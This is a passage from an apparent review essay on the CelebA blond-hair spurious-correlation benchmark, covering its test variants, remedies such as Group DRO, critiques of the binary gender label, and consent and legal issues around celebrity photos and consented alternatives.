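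In *Towards Unbiased Continual Learning*, Capitani, Bonicelli and colleagues removed that difference by building tests from 16 CelebA attributes, including all three in the table, and fixing each attribute's correlation with gender at 95%. Each training set has 4,480 images. Half show the target attribute and half show men, so each of the two small groups has 112 images. Each test group has 100 images, except in the heavy makeup test, for which CelebA had too few.

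This design makes the attributes comparable but changes the blond-hair task. Predicting hair color from gender alone is now right 95% of the time, whereas in the original training set it is no more accurate than always giving the same answer. Almost any attribute might work as a shortcut test under those conditions, so failure on one of these tests is weak evidence that CelebA's natural correlation would cause the same failure. The tests were also designed for networks that learn one task after another, so low scores can be partly due to forgetting.

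### Replacing gender with a watermark

Delzer and Bender added a spurious attribute themselves, a watermark in the lower right corner of every photograph, and trained a network to recognise smiles. The watermark ranges from invisible to solid, and they count it as bold if it is more than half opaque. In one version, 98% of the photographs of smiling people have a bold watermark and 98% of the other photographs have a faint one.

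Another version reproduces the asymmetry of the blond-hair correlation. Half of the people who are not smiling have a bold watermark, much as about half of non-blond people in CelebA are women. But 98% of smiling people have a faint watermark, so smiling people with a bold one are the rare group, like blond men in CelebA.

The main advantage of using watermarks is that the researchers have more control. They know exactly how bold each watermark is, whereas a gender label can be wrong. They can also add any watermark to any face, so they had plenty of test images. Their test set has 4,850 images in each group, which keeps the standard error of a group's accuracy below about 0.7 points. Their blond-hair test had only 165 blond men, so the standard error for that group can reach 3.9 points.

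It is also much easier to see whether the network uses the shortcut here than with hair and gender, which can't be separated as cleanly. A smile is at the mouth and the watermark is in the corner, so a map of influential regions can distinguish them. In some of their examples, the network made almost no use of the mouth. When they used an automatic editor to change a network's answer from "not smiling" to "smiling", one of the edits made the watermark bolder and left the mouth unchanged.

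The watermark test is less realistic than the one using gender. Real photographs contain similar marks, but a watermark, unlike gender, is a single simple cue with no connection to the face. A method that teaches a network to ignore one corner of a picture may not be able to separate a man's hair from the rest of his appearance. Networks also fail far more severely on the watermark test than on blond hair, so a large improvement on the watermark may not predict one on gender.

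### Blond hair grouped by other attributes

Most of the tests so far change the target attribute. *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* keeps blond hair as the target and changes the attribute that defines the groups, which shows whether the choice of gender was arbitrary.

Its training setup is unusual. The researchers wanted to learn about spurious features from one task, recognising eyeglasses, and apply that knowledge to another, recognising blond hair. They randomly divided CelebA's images between the two tasks and trained the hair classifier only on people without the Young label, which left 17,973 training images. The ordinarily trained model made no use of the eyeglasses task, and the researchers chose its settings by average validation accuracy. They then calculated its worst-group accuracy separately for each of 38 attributes:

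| Attribute used to form the groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Male | 22.9% |
| Wearing_Lipstick | 51.3% |
| Heavy_Makeup | 71.0% |
| Smiling | 72.2% |
| Attractive | 75.0% |
| Bald, Black_Hair or Mustache | 80.8% |

The model is the same in every row. When the groups are based on smiling, the blond men are mixed in with many more blond women, whom the model usually classifies correctly, so its errors on the men barely show in the score. Lipstick separates the sexes fairly well, so grouping by lipstick makes more of the problem visible.

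The 80.8% score appears for several attributes, probably because nobody in the test set was both blond and bald, or both blond and black-haired. When such a group is empty, the worst group is everyone labelled blond. Scores between 71% and 81% are therefore close to the model's overall accuracy on blond people.

A few attributes scored 0%, including goatees, sideburns and neckties, but these groups probably contained only one or two blond people, so one or two mistakes could produce that score. Among the other attributes, Male scored lowest at 22.86%, well below the next lowest, receding hairline, at 41.2%. The Male test group was also small. Its score matches 8 correct answers out of 35, which would have a standard error of about 7 points, far too little to close the gap with smiling or attractiveness.

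Of the attributes CelebA records, gender best exposes the failure on blond hair. The cause could still be something else, such as hair length, which CelebA doesn't label and so could not be tested. The 22.9% score isn't comparable with the usual scores because the model was trained on fewer people, all of them older, and some older people have grey or white hair.

Group DRO can do worse than ordinary training when groups combine several attributes. When Seo and colleagues formed eight groups from hair colour, gender and heavy makeup, Group DRO averaged 81.1% across the groups, compared with 83.6% for ordinary training. Blond men with heavy makeup must be almost absent from the data, so Group DRO may have concentrated on a handful of images. Bias can also depend on which attribute in a pair is being predicted. Recognising whether someone is chubby showed a bias related to heavy makeup, but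 the reverse was not true.

### Is blond hair an extreme case?

Seo and colleagues provide the best evidence, because they used the same network and the same spurious attribute for every target. They excluded seven of the 39 possible targets for having too few test images in one group, and 26 of the remaining 32 showed a bias.

Blond hair is near the middle of those 26 targets, so it can't have been picked as the most severe failure available. Its accuracy over all images was 15.3 points higher than its mean group accuracy, a difference that was larger for 13 other targets and smaller for 12. Its worst-group accuracy of 41.0% was better than that of 17 others. The excluded targets include moustaches, goatees and baldness, which are among the attributes most closely tied to gender, so the full set of labels would probably make blond hair's failure look even milder by comparison.

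The remedies are where it stands out:

| Target | Ordinary training | Class weighting | Pseudo-attributes | Group DRO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wearing_Hat | 85.1% | 93.6% | 94.9% | 94.7% |
| Gray_Hair | 42.5% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 88.6% |
| Blond_Hair | 41.0% | 53.6% | 82.5% | 87.9% |
| Pale_Skin | 36.6% | 85.4% | 88.6% | 87.7% |
| Wearing_Earrings | 26.3% | 47.2% | 72.8% | 75.2% |
| Heavy_Makeup | 17.4% | 28.9% | 39.8% | 21.4% |
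| Wearing_Necklace | 2.7% | 30.4% | 41.9% | 24.3% |
| Average of all 26 | 36.8% | 58.0% | 67.8% | 68.0% |

The pseudo-attribute column shows results for the paper's own method, which uses no gender labels in training. The method trains a network the ordinary way, sorts each class into clusters of images with similar features, and treats the clusters as stand-ins for the unknown groups. It then trains a second network with more weight on clusters that are small or have a high average loss. Both criteria matter on blond hair, where weighting by loss alone scored 57.4% and weighting by size alone scored 76.6%.

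Class weighting gives blond images more weight regardless of gender, so it corrects only for the rarity of the target label. For pale skin, it achieved nearly all of Group DRO's gain, so most of that failure came from the label's rarity. For blond hair, it achieved only about a quarter of the gain, a smaller share than for any other target except lipstick. The overall rarity of blond hair is therefore a poor explanation for the failure on blond men. The rest of the failure could come from the link with gender or from the shortage of blond men in particular, which class weighting does not correct.

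Training for 100 epochs may also account for some of the shortfall, since LaBonte and colleagues found that upweighting blond images can stop working in long runs.

With Group DRO, blond hair had the fourth-highest worst-group accuracy of the 26 targets, about 20 points above their average. Knowing the groups leaves much of the problem unsolved on many other CelebA labels, which a researcher who saw only the blond-hair results would not expect. Worse labels and smaller test groups, as with heavy makeup, may explain part of the difference. But both are common in real data, so the blond-hair test probably overstates how well the remedies would work on a new task.

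## The binary gender label

CelebA's Male label is a yes-or-no judgement made from a photograph, but most papers on the blond-hair task call it "gender". Critics of gender-recognition software object to equating such a judgement with a person's gender. Only part of their criticism applies to a test that predicts hair colour, but the label's vagueness also limits what a good score can show about a classifier.

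### From "not male" to "female"

CelebA has a Male label but none called "female" or "gender". If Male is false, the labeller did not mark the person as male, perhaps because the person looked like a woman or because the labeller could not decide. Park and He note that the documentation does not explain how labellers resolved ambiguous cases. Researchers nevertheless treat a false value as "female".

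Papers also use different terms for the label. Most use "gender", Jung and colleagues use "sex", and Park and He use "perceived sex". *Fairness GAN* (2018) uses Male as its protected attribute "without further delving into the social construction of gender".

Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025), in *Fairness through Feedback*, distinguish three things that these names conflate. Sex refers to biological characteristics, gender to how people understand themselves, and gender expression to how they present themselves to others. A stranger looking at a photograph can see only gender expression and some physical features. A transgender woman in CelebA may therefore be labelled Male or not, depending on how she looked to the labeller, and a non-binary person is counted as either male or female. The audits of the Male label compared it with the judgements of other strangers, so even a low error rate would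 not show that the label matches people's own accounts of their gender.

The benchmark sorts results into only two gender categories, so it cannot show whether a classifier does worse on transgender or non-binary people than on others.

### The critique of automatic gender recognition

In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) examined 58 papers on gender recognition from seven leading pattern recognition publications. Of these, 94.8% treated gender as having two categories, 72.4% treated it as unchangeable, and 60.3% treated it as visible in the body. Many of the remaining papers did not discuss the question. One paper, in discussing its errors, suggested that a person tagged as female was really a man in a wig, without considering that the tag might be right.

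Keyes argues that the problem is more fundamental than poor accuracy. If people's own knowledge determines their gender, it is wrong for software to assign one from outside, even when its answer is right. Adding transgender people to the training data would not solve that. The practical risks Keyes describes come from using the software. If it controlled access to bathrooms, for example, a wrong answer could lead to a confrontation with security staff or the police.

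Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, measured how often commercial services get gender wrong. They collected 2,450 clear photographs of single faces from Instagram, 350 for each of seven gender hashtags, and took the hashtag as the person's own description. They then ran the photographs through four services:

| Hashtag | Average correct | Range across services |
|---|---:|---:|
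| Woman | 98.3% | 95.1–100% |
| Man | 97.6% | 95.4–99.4% |
| Trans woman | 87.3% | 77.4–94.3% |
| Trans man | 70.5% | 61.7–76.0% |
| Agender, genderqueer or non-binary | 0% | 0% |

The last row follows from the design of the services, which could only return "male" or "female". The other rows are measurements, and the 27-point gap between men and trans men is far too large to be chance. But people who use such hashtags may not be typical of transgender people, and some of those who used the "man" and "woman" hashtags may also be transgender. The figures show how far a judgement based on appearance can differ from a person's own account, but they do not give an error rate for CelebA, because people labelled its photographs.

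*How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the documentation of 92 image databases used in facial analysis. Thirty-three had a gender label for every image, but only four of those 33 described how the labels were assigned, and only two gave a source for their categories. The documentation often described lighting and camera angles at length. CelebA's sparse account of its labels is therefore fairly typical.

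### How much of this applies to hair colour?

A blond-hair classifier does not output a gender, so it cannot misgender someone at a door or on a shop's screen. But the same assumptions can affect research that is not about gender. About half of the papers Keyes examined used gender recognition only to test a more general method, much as researchers use CelebA, and 96.7% of those papers treated gender as binary.

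Some work on the blond-hair task also predicts gender. D2CP trains one branch of its network to predict a guessed gender label, and Cohen and colleagues used a gender classifier to measure what their edits changed. These predictions are research tools, but they are still gender recognition, and someone could reuse the classifiers for other purposes.

The assumption that gender never changes is less of a problem in CelebA itself, because each photograph has its own label. Someone who transitioned between two photographs could correctly have the Male label in one and not in the other. To clean up the labels, Liu and Guo propose replacing a person's conflicting labels with a single prediction, which would treat such a difference as a mistake.

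### The case for keeping a gender label

A stranger's impression of a person's gender may be a better guide to what a network can detect in a photograph than the person's own account. Perceived gender is the relevant variable for testing whether a classifier misses blond hair on people who look masculine. Meister, Zhao and colleagues take this approach in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, defining their labels as "binarized perceived gender expression". Testing whether the classifier works equally well for people of every gender would require each person's own account.

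This defends the use of perceived gender but does not explain why there should be only two categories. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which labels people in a large collection of web images, argues that visual cues are generally inadequate for recognising non-binary people. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) offers some support, since an automatic labeller given "nonbinary" as an added option chose it for only 332 of about 5.7 million people in the images. This count is not an estimate of how many of them looked non-binary to a human, but it suggests that adding the word to a list of options achieves little.

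With an "unclear" option, labellers would not have to guess at identity, because the label records only that they could not decide. Scheuerman and colleagues found one face database, RAF-DB, that marks 5% of its people as "unsure". At that rate, CelebA's test set would contain about 1,000 such photographs. If the usual share were blond, about 130 would show blond people, not many fewer than the 180 that show blond men. The real number could be much lower, since celebrities often dress and groom themselves in conventionally gendered ways for photographs.

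A scale of how masculine each face looks would be even more useful for studying shortcuts. If a classifier relies on masculine features, its accuracy on blond people should fall steadily as faces look more masculine. With the binary label, researchers can measure only the average accuracy for each of the two groups into which the labellers sorted the faces.

Another argument for the label is that nobody could have measured the failure on blond men without one. The critics partly agree. Scheuerman and colleagues write that ignoring race and gender leads to unequal results, and ask for better documentation and more careful categories. Keyes suggests asking whether gender is the variable of interest or a stand-in for something researchers could measure directly. On the blond-hair task, gender may be a stand-in for hair length, which CelebA does not record. Its other labels are poorer substitutes,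 and grouping by lipstick instead of gender would have hidden much of the failure.

Measuring unequal accuracy requires gender labels only on the test images. It does not require training a network to predict gender, and does not justify treating the label as a fact about the person.

#### Stating the limits

Authors now often acknowledge these problems. *Attention IoU* says in a footnote that it follows existing practice in using the Male label, although the label forces people's presentation into two categories and its standards are unclear. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* warns that perceived labels can misgender people and that its own two categories contribute to the erasure of non-binary people. Meister and colleagues say they do not condone automatic gender recognition in practice, and admit that calling their classifier a "gender artifact model" does not change what it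 is.

These statements improve on the 12 human–computer interaction papers that Keyes also reviewed, none of which mentioned any limits in how their software treated gender. They help readers interpret a result correctly, but they don't change the data. If every paper uses the label because earlier papers did, the acknowledgement can become routine.

Researchers have not yet settled on an alternative. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) infers gender from words such as "man" and "father" in two captions of each image, and keeps the image only if both captions indicate the same gender, male or female. This makes the labels more consistent by dropping the people who are hardest to classify, so the results cannot show how models treat them.

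Quaresmini and Zanotti propose letting people correct a system's answer about their gender, as they might correct another person. That could work for a service with users, but nobody in CelebA sees their label. Researchers could look for public statements by the celebrities instead. The labels in the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of politicians' photographs, were similarly based on names and titles such as "Ms" along with appearance. Using such statements would make CelebA's labels a better record of gender, though not necessarily of what is visible in the photographs.

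### Gender as a bundle of visible cues

Even a perfectly consistent Male label would combine many features that a classifier could use separately. Park and He found that Male has a correlation of −0.79 with lipstick, −0.67 with heavy makeup and 0.33 with neckties in CelebA. When they grouped the labels by how often they occur together, blond hair was in the same cluster as lipstick, earrings, wavy hair and youth, while Male was in one with facial hair, neckties, baldness and grey hair.

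Features within a cluster can be almost unrelated. Neckties, for example, correlate with the facial-hair labels at only 0.06 to 0.10, so a model could learn to ignore neckties and still respond to beards, or the reverse.

Meister and colleagues showed that such cues can spread widely through a picture. They trained models to predict the gender label from altered images in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The score below is the chance that a model ranks a random pair of images, one with each gender label, in the right order, so guessing would give 50%.

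| What the model received | Score |
|---|---:|
| The whole image | 93.4% |
| The person on a black background | 92.7% |
| The person's silhouette on a black background | 74.8% |
| The scene, with a rectangle covering the person | 70.8% |
| The positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8% |
| Those points, resized and centred | 58.0% |
| The image's average red, green and blue | 58.0% |

Three numbers for average colour were enough to predict gender better than chance, probably in part because many of the men were on grassy sports fields. CelebA's photographs are close-ups, so scenery and body pose must matter less there, but clothing at the neck, the angle of the head and the background colour could still help predict gender. Meister and colleagues conclude that removing every trace of gender from such datasets is largely infeasible. They recommend measuring accuracy for each group and using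 methods designed to handle differences between groups.

Balancing the four groups removes the correlation between hair colour and the Male label, but among men it can leave correlations between hair colour and the individual cues bundled into that label, such as beards. Suppose that 10% of blond men and 30% of non-blond men had beards. In a balanced training set, half of the men would be blond, but only a quarter of the bearded men would be. A network could still lower its loss by treating a beard as evidence against blond hair, even though the Male label no longer predicted hair colour.

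The usual score might not reveal this. If 20 of the 180 blond men in the test set had beards, a classifier could recognise half of the bearded men and 95% of the others and still score 90% on the group. Jung and colleagues found that a model trained to ignore the sex of the face became more sensitive to hair length, so one cue had replaced another.

A high worst-group accuracy therefore shows that a classifier does well on average within each combination of labels, but the classifier may still rely on cues such as beards, makeup or hair length. CelebA has labels for some of these cues, so accuracy could be measured separately for them, but with 20 bearded blond men the standard error could reach 11 percentage points. A reliable test for beards would need many more photographs of bearded blond men, or edited pairs that differ only in the beard.

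## Consent and the use of celebrity faces

Nobody appears to have asked the 10,177 people in CelebA for permission to use their photographs. Recognising hair colour is one of the milder uses of the dataset, but the blond-hair test helps keep it in circulation, and people also use it for face recognition and face generation. Researchers could build a more precise test set from photographs of consenting people for a small fraction of the cost of new training images.

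### What the terms allow

CelebA's photographs were originally used for face recognition. *Deep Learning Face Representation by Joint Identification-Verification* (2014) describes CelebFaces+, a set of 202,599 celebrity images from the internet, and uses it to train a system that decides whether two photographs show the same person. Liu and colleagues, who built CelebA, cite that paper as the source of their images. Both datasets have the same number of images and people, so CelebA is apparently all of CelebFaces+ with labels added. Liu and colleagues' paper on CelebA doesn't mention consent.

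MMLAB states on its download page that the images are not its property. The researchers do not own the copyrights either, according to the dataset's README file, which is reproduced on DagsHub (a site for sharing machine-learning projects). The owners are presumably photographers, picture agencies and publishers. MMLAB can set conditions for downloading its files but can't grant rights to photographs it doesn't own.

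CelebA's user agreement allows only non-commercial research and prohibits commercial use of the images or "derived data", but it does not specify whether a trained network counts as derived data. Users may copy the dataset within one site of their own organisation but may not otherwise pass on any part of it. The agreement includes no procedure for people to have their photographs removed, though they could write to the two researchers listed on the dataset's page as contacts for questions.

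These terms have hardly changed. An older copy of MMLAB's page has the same agreement, which was still unchanged in June 2025, but the older copy's list of suggested uses does not include face recognition. According to the README, the identity numbers date from June 2017, nearly two years after the first release. MMLAB provides them only on request, but a public copy of the dataset on the file-sharing site Academic Torrents includes them. In September 2026, TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, still listed CelebA in its catalogue.

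### Consent and copyright

Prabhu and Birhane, in *Large image datasets* (2020), trace the principle of informed consent to the Nuremberg Code of 1947 and the Helsinki Declaration of 1964, which set rules for medical research after the Nazi experiments. Psychologists and doctors have long applied this principle to photographs of their subjects. Prabhu and Birhane object that computer-vision researchers dropped it when they began collecting images from the web in bulk. Their main example is ImageNet, but the objection applies equally to CelebA.

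Researchers sometimes treat a permissive copyright licence as a substitute for consent. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* and *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020) both reject this, because a licence comes from the owner of the photograph, not the person in it. The second work adds that consent means nothing unless researchers obtain it beforehand. CelebA does not have its subjects' consent, and its documentation shows no licence from the photographers.

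University ethics boards may not review studies that use CelebA. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) examined personal information in a large dataset scraped from the web, and the researchers' ethics board did not consider the study human subjects research because the data came from the web. Other boards could apply the same reasoning to CelebA.

### Biometric law

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, so anyone who stores it needs a legal basis. Stricter rules apply to biometric data, which come from technical processing that makes it possible to identify a person uniquely. Training a hair classifier does not normally involve such processing, but training a face-recognition system with CelebA's identity numbers does. The stricter rules make exceptions for explicit consent, some scientific research,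 and data that people have manifestly made public themselves. The last exception fits press photographs poorly because someone other than the person pictured published them.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires private organisations to get a written release before they collect a scan of a person's face geometry. The Act excludes photographs, but it is arguable whether it also excludes measurements taken from them. CelebA includes a few such measurements, the positions of five landmarks on each face. These landmarks are meant for aligning pictures and are unlikely to identify anyone, so the blond-hair test carries much less risk than face recognition under BIPA or the GDPR's rules on biometric data. The GDPR's ordinary rules on personal data could still apply to a European university that keeps a copy of the dataset.

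### Labels that judge people

*FACET*, in which Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues introduce a fairness benchmark from Meta, calls CelebA labels such as Attractive, Big_Lips and Chubby "subjective and potentially harmful". These faults are separate, since careful annotators might all agree that someone is chubby, and that person could still object to having the word attached to their face in a public dataset. Big_Lips and Big_Nose also imply a normal size, which the labellers must have judged against faces familiar to them.

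How researchers use such a label also matters. *Fairness GAN* used the Attractive label as a stand-in for a decision about a person, and tested whether that decision could be made fairer across gender and skin tone. Park and He treat the same label as evidence of the labellers' prejudices. An audit like theirs would be impossible if everyone deleted the label, which is a reason to archive it but not to include it in every download.

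The blond-hair test needs only the Blond_Hair and Male labels. A version of the dataset without the other 38 labels would give the same scores, but researchers couldn't use it to test other attribute pairs or to look more closely at cues such as beards and lipstick.

### Who is in the collection

CelebA has no label for race. *Fairness GAN* sorted all 10,177 people by hand into a lighter and a darker group, judging skin tone from one photograph of each person. It used the Fitzpatrick scale, which Gustafson and colleagues avoid because it was designed to estimate sunburn risk and distinguishes darker skin tones poorly. Lighting also changes how skin looks, and skin tone is not race, so these groups can't be used as a racial breakdown.

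The collection is skewed towards people who look young. *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* used 17,973 images without the Young label from what seems to have been half of the training set, which implies that about 78% of the training images have the label. The labellers were aged 20 to 30, so their idea of "young" may have been narrow. Scores on blond men therefore mostly measure how well a classifier works on youthful celebrities in professional photographs. It could do worse on older men, whose blond hair may be partly grey.

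### Reuse and withdrawn datasets

MMLAB recommends CelebA for face recognition and for "face editing & synthesis". It offers *CelebAMask HQ*, a derivative with hand-drawn outlines of hair and facial features, for the same purposes. An actor who didn't mind helping train a hair classifier might well object to a system that could identify them in a crowd. Researchers who use the blond-hair test are not responsible for such systems, but a popular benchmark gives websites a reason to keep hosting the images.

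Withdrawing a dataset does not necessarily stop people using it. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, studied 946 papers that cited three collections of faces or people. The creators of two of these, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, had withdrawn them in April 2019 after criticism. In a sample of about a fifth of the relevant papers, the researchers still found these uses in papers published in 2020:

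| Withdrawn dataset | Uses in 2020 | Through the original | Through derivatives or trained models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MS-Celeb-1M | 54 | 11 | 43 |
| DukeMTMC | 73 | 1 | 72 |

The total number of uses must have been in the hundreds. Some of these projects probably began before the withdrawal, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. But MS-Celeb-1M was still available on Academic Torrents and the Internet Archive, and most of the later uses did not involve the original files.

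Licences didn't work much better. MS-Celeb-1M was for non-commercial research only, but only three of 21 public code repositories that offered networks trained on it repeated that restriction. The other 18 had licences that allowed commercial use.

Peng and colleagues listed CelebA among 54 candidate datasets but did not study it, so these figures don't show how often people break its terms. CelebA does share some weaknesses with the datasets they studied. Copies and derivatives are easy to find, and its agreement does not mention trained networks. If MMLAB withdrew CelebA, researchers would probably keep using the blond-hair test.

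### The case for continuing to use it

Defenders of CelebA can point out that its subjects are public figures. Most of them posed for professional photographers and must have expected the pictures to circulate, and a hair label reveals nothing that wasn't already visible in the published photo. This answers the privacy objection fairly well for blond hair, but poorly for face recognition or the Chubby label. Fame can also strengthen a person's objection, because celebrities earn money from their likeness. *MICo-150K* (2025), a dataset for combining several images into one, withholds its celebrity photographs both for this reason and for privacy.

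"Celebrity" can also be a loose category. Journalists and researchers found that many people in MS-Celeb-1M were fairly ordinary citizens. That finding doesn't carry over to CelebA, a different and much smaller collection, but Liu and colleagues do not explain how its 10,177 people were chosen.

Another defence is that the images are already everywhere, so one more paper makes no difference. Evidence on withdrawn datasets supports the claim that the images are widespread, but Peng and colleagues argue that creators can also use a withdrawal to tell researchers to stop using a dataset, provided they give their reasons. Microsoft said only that it took down MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over", which gave researchers no reason to avoid the remaining copies. Peng and colleagues also want conferences to make authors justify their choice of dataset and confirm that they followed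 its terms. Such a rule could reduce the use of CelebA even if the files stay available.

The scientific argument for continuing to use CelebA is that a shared test lets researchers compare new methods with old ones. This argument has some merit because the results go back to 2019. However, many of the published scores are already hard to compare, and the large comparison by Bell and colleagues suggests that rerunning the main methods on a new dataset would be practical.

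### Could the test work without showing faces?

Researchers could blur or cover the faces and leave the hair visible. This would remove the jaws, beards and makeup that a classifier might use as a shortcut, so the test would lose much of what it is meant to detect. It might not hide people's identities either, because tattoos and other marks can identify them.

Researchers could distribute features computed from CelebA's photographs instead of the photographs themselves. *Photo Dating by Facial Age Aggregation* (2025), which uses pictures from a film database, releases labels, links and precomputed features but not the images, partly because the people in them did not give explicit consent. With such features for CelebA, anyone could still test methods that refit only a network's last layer, but nobody could test methods that train the whole network or recheck a doubtful hair label. Features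 from a face-recognition network can also identify people.

### Photographs from people who agreed

Several datasets now contain images or videos of people who consented. The best known are Meta's two Casual Conversations collections and Sony AI's FHIBE, which *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues) introduced in November 2025.

| Dataset | People | Size | Location | Hair colour |
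|---|---:|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 10,177 | 202,599 images | Not recorded | Labelled by strangers |
| Casual Conversations v1 | 3,011 | 45,186 videos | Five US cities | Not among its listed labels |
| Casual Conversations v2 | 5,567 | 26,467 videos | Seven countries | Not among its listed labels |
| FHIBE | 1,981 | 10,318 images | 81 countries and areas | Mostly self-reported, 13 colours |

The Casual Conversations videos mostly show a head and shoulders facing the camera, much like CelebA's photographs, but someone would have to add hair labels. The videos are also less varied than web images, which could make hair unusually easy to recognise.

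For FHIBE, Xiang and colleagues wrote consent forms to meet the GDPR's requirements and paid the people in the images a median of 12 times the local minimum wage. Participants can withdraw at any time and keep the money. They gave their pronouns and described their own hair, including its style, which CelebA records only in part. These descriptions could help separate the effects of hair length from those of the face. In one experiment, CLIP often misclassified the gender of long-haired people with he/him pronouns.

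FHIBE can't simply replace CelebA. Its creators designed it for measuring and reducing bias in existing models, not for training new ones. It probably contains few blond men, since only about 10% of its images come from Europe and North America. If half of its images showed men and 2% of those men were blond, the same share as in CelebA, it would have about 100 images of blond men.

#### What a new test set would cost

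Xiang and colleagues reported paying nearly $308,500 for 28,703 images and keeping 10,318, or about $30 for each image kept. They spent about $450,000 more on quality checks, legal services and the data platform, not counting the time of 25 staff. At $30 an image, replacing CelebA's 162,770 training images would cost roughly $4.9 million.

A test set would be much cheaper. With one photograph each of 900 blond men, a score of 90% would have a standard error of one percentage point, less than half that of the present test even before allowing for CelebA's repeated faces. Those photographs would cost about $27,000, and four groups of 900 would cost $108,000, plus the fixed costs. Researchers who kept CelebA for training would still be using photographs without consent. But zero-shot models need no CelebA training images, so for them the new set could replace CelebA altogether.

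The real price would probably be higher, because companies that recruit participants pay more for people who are hard to find. Higher pay also encourages fraud. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 images because they suspected that the people who submitted them were not the people shown. The removed images were more likely to show people with lighter skin and European, American or Oceanian ancestry, who are also the most likely to be blond.

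Letting people withdraw their images also means the benchmark can change over time. Xiang and colleagues promise to replace a withdrawn image with a similar one where they can, but replacing five of 180 images could still shift a score by up to 2.8 points, as much as many published improvements. Replacing five of 900 images could shift it by at most 0.6 points.

### Generated faces and tests without people

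Image generators can produce any number of images of blond men who are not real people. They could also vary hair colour, hair length and face shape separately, which would help test whether a classifier uses gender as a shortcut for predicting hair colour.

Most generated faces still depend on photographs of real people. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), a review of artificial datasets for face recognition, lists CASIA-WebFace among the usual sources for training the generators. That dataset has 494,414 images, which its creators took from the film site IMDb without consent. *SynthFaces* (2026) checks that its generated people don't closely resemble real ones, but its generator learned from measurements of real faces, and it claims no formal guarantee of privacy. One exception is DigiFace-1M, whose creators used face scans from people who had explicitly agreed.

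Generated faces would also carry the generator's biases. If it tended to give blond men longer hair or softer jaws, the test would partly measure the effect of those features. And researchers would have to choose how many blond men to generate, so the benchmark would lose the naturally occurring correlation that made CelebA appealing to them.

Researchers can compare methods for handling spurious correlations without using pictures of people. Waterbirds, for example, asks for a classification of birds, so consent is not an issue, and its test groups are larger than CelebA's group of blond men. Its correlation is artificial, but researchers could look for natural ones in photographs of animals or objects. Testing whether a classifier works as well for men as for women, however, does require pictures of people.
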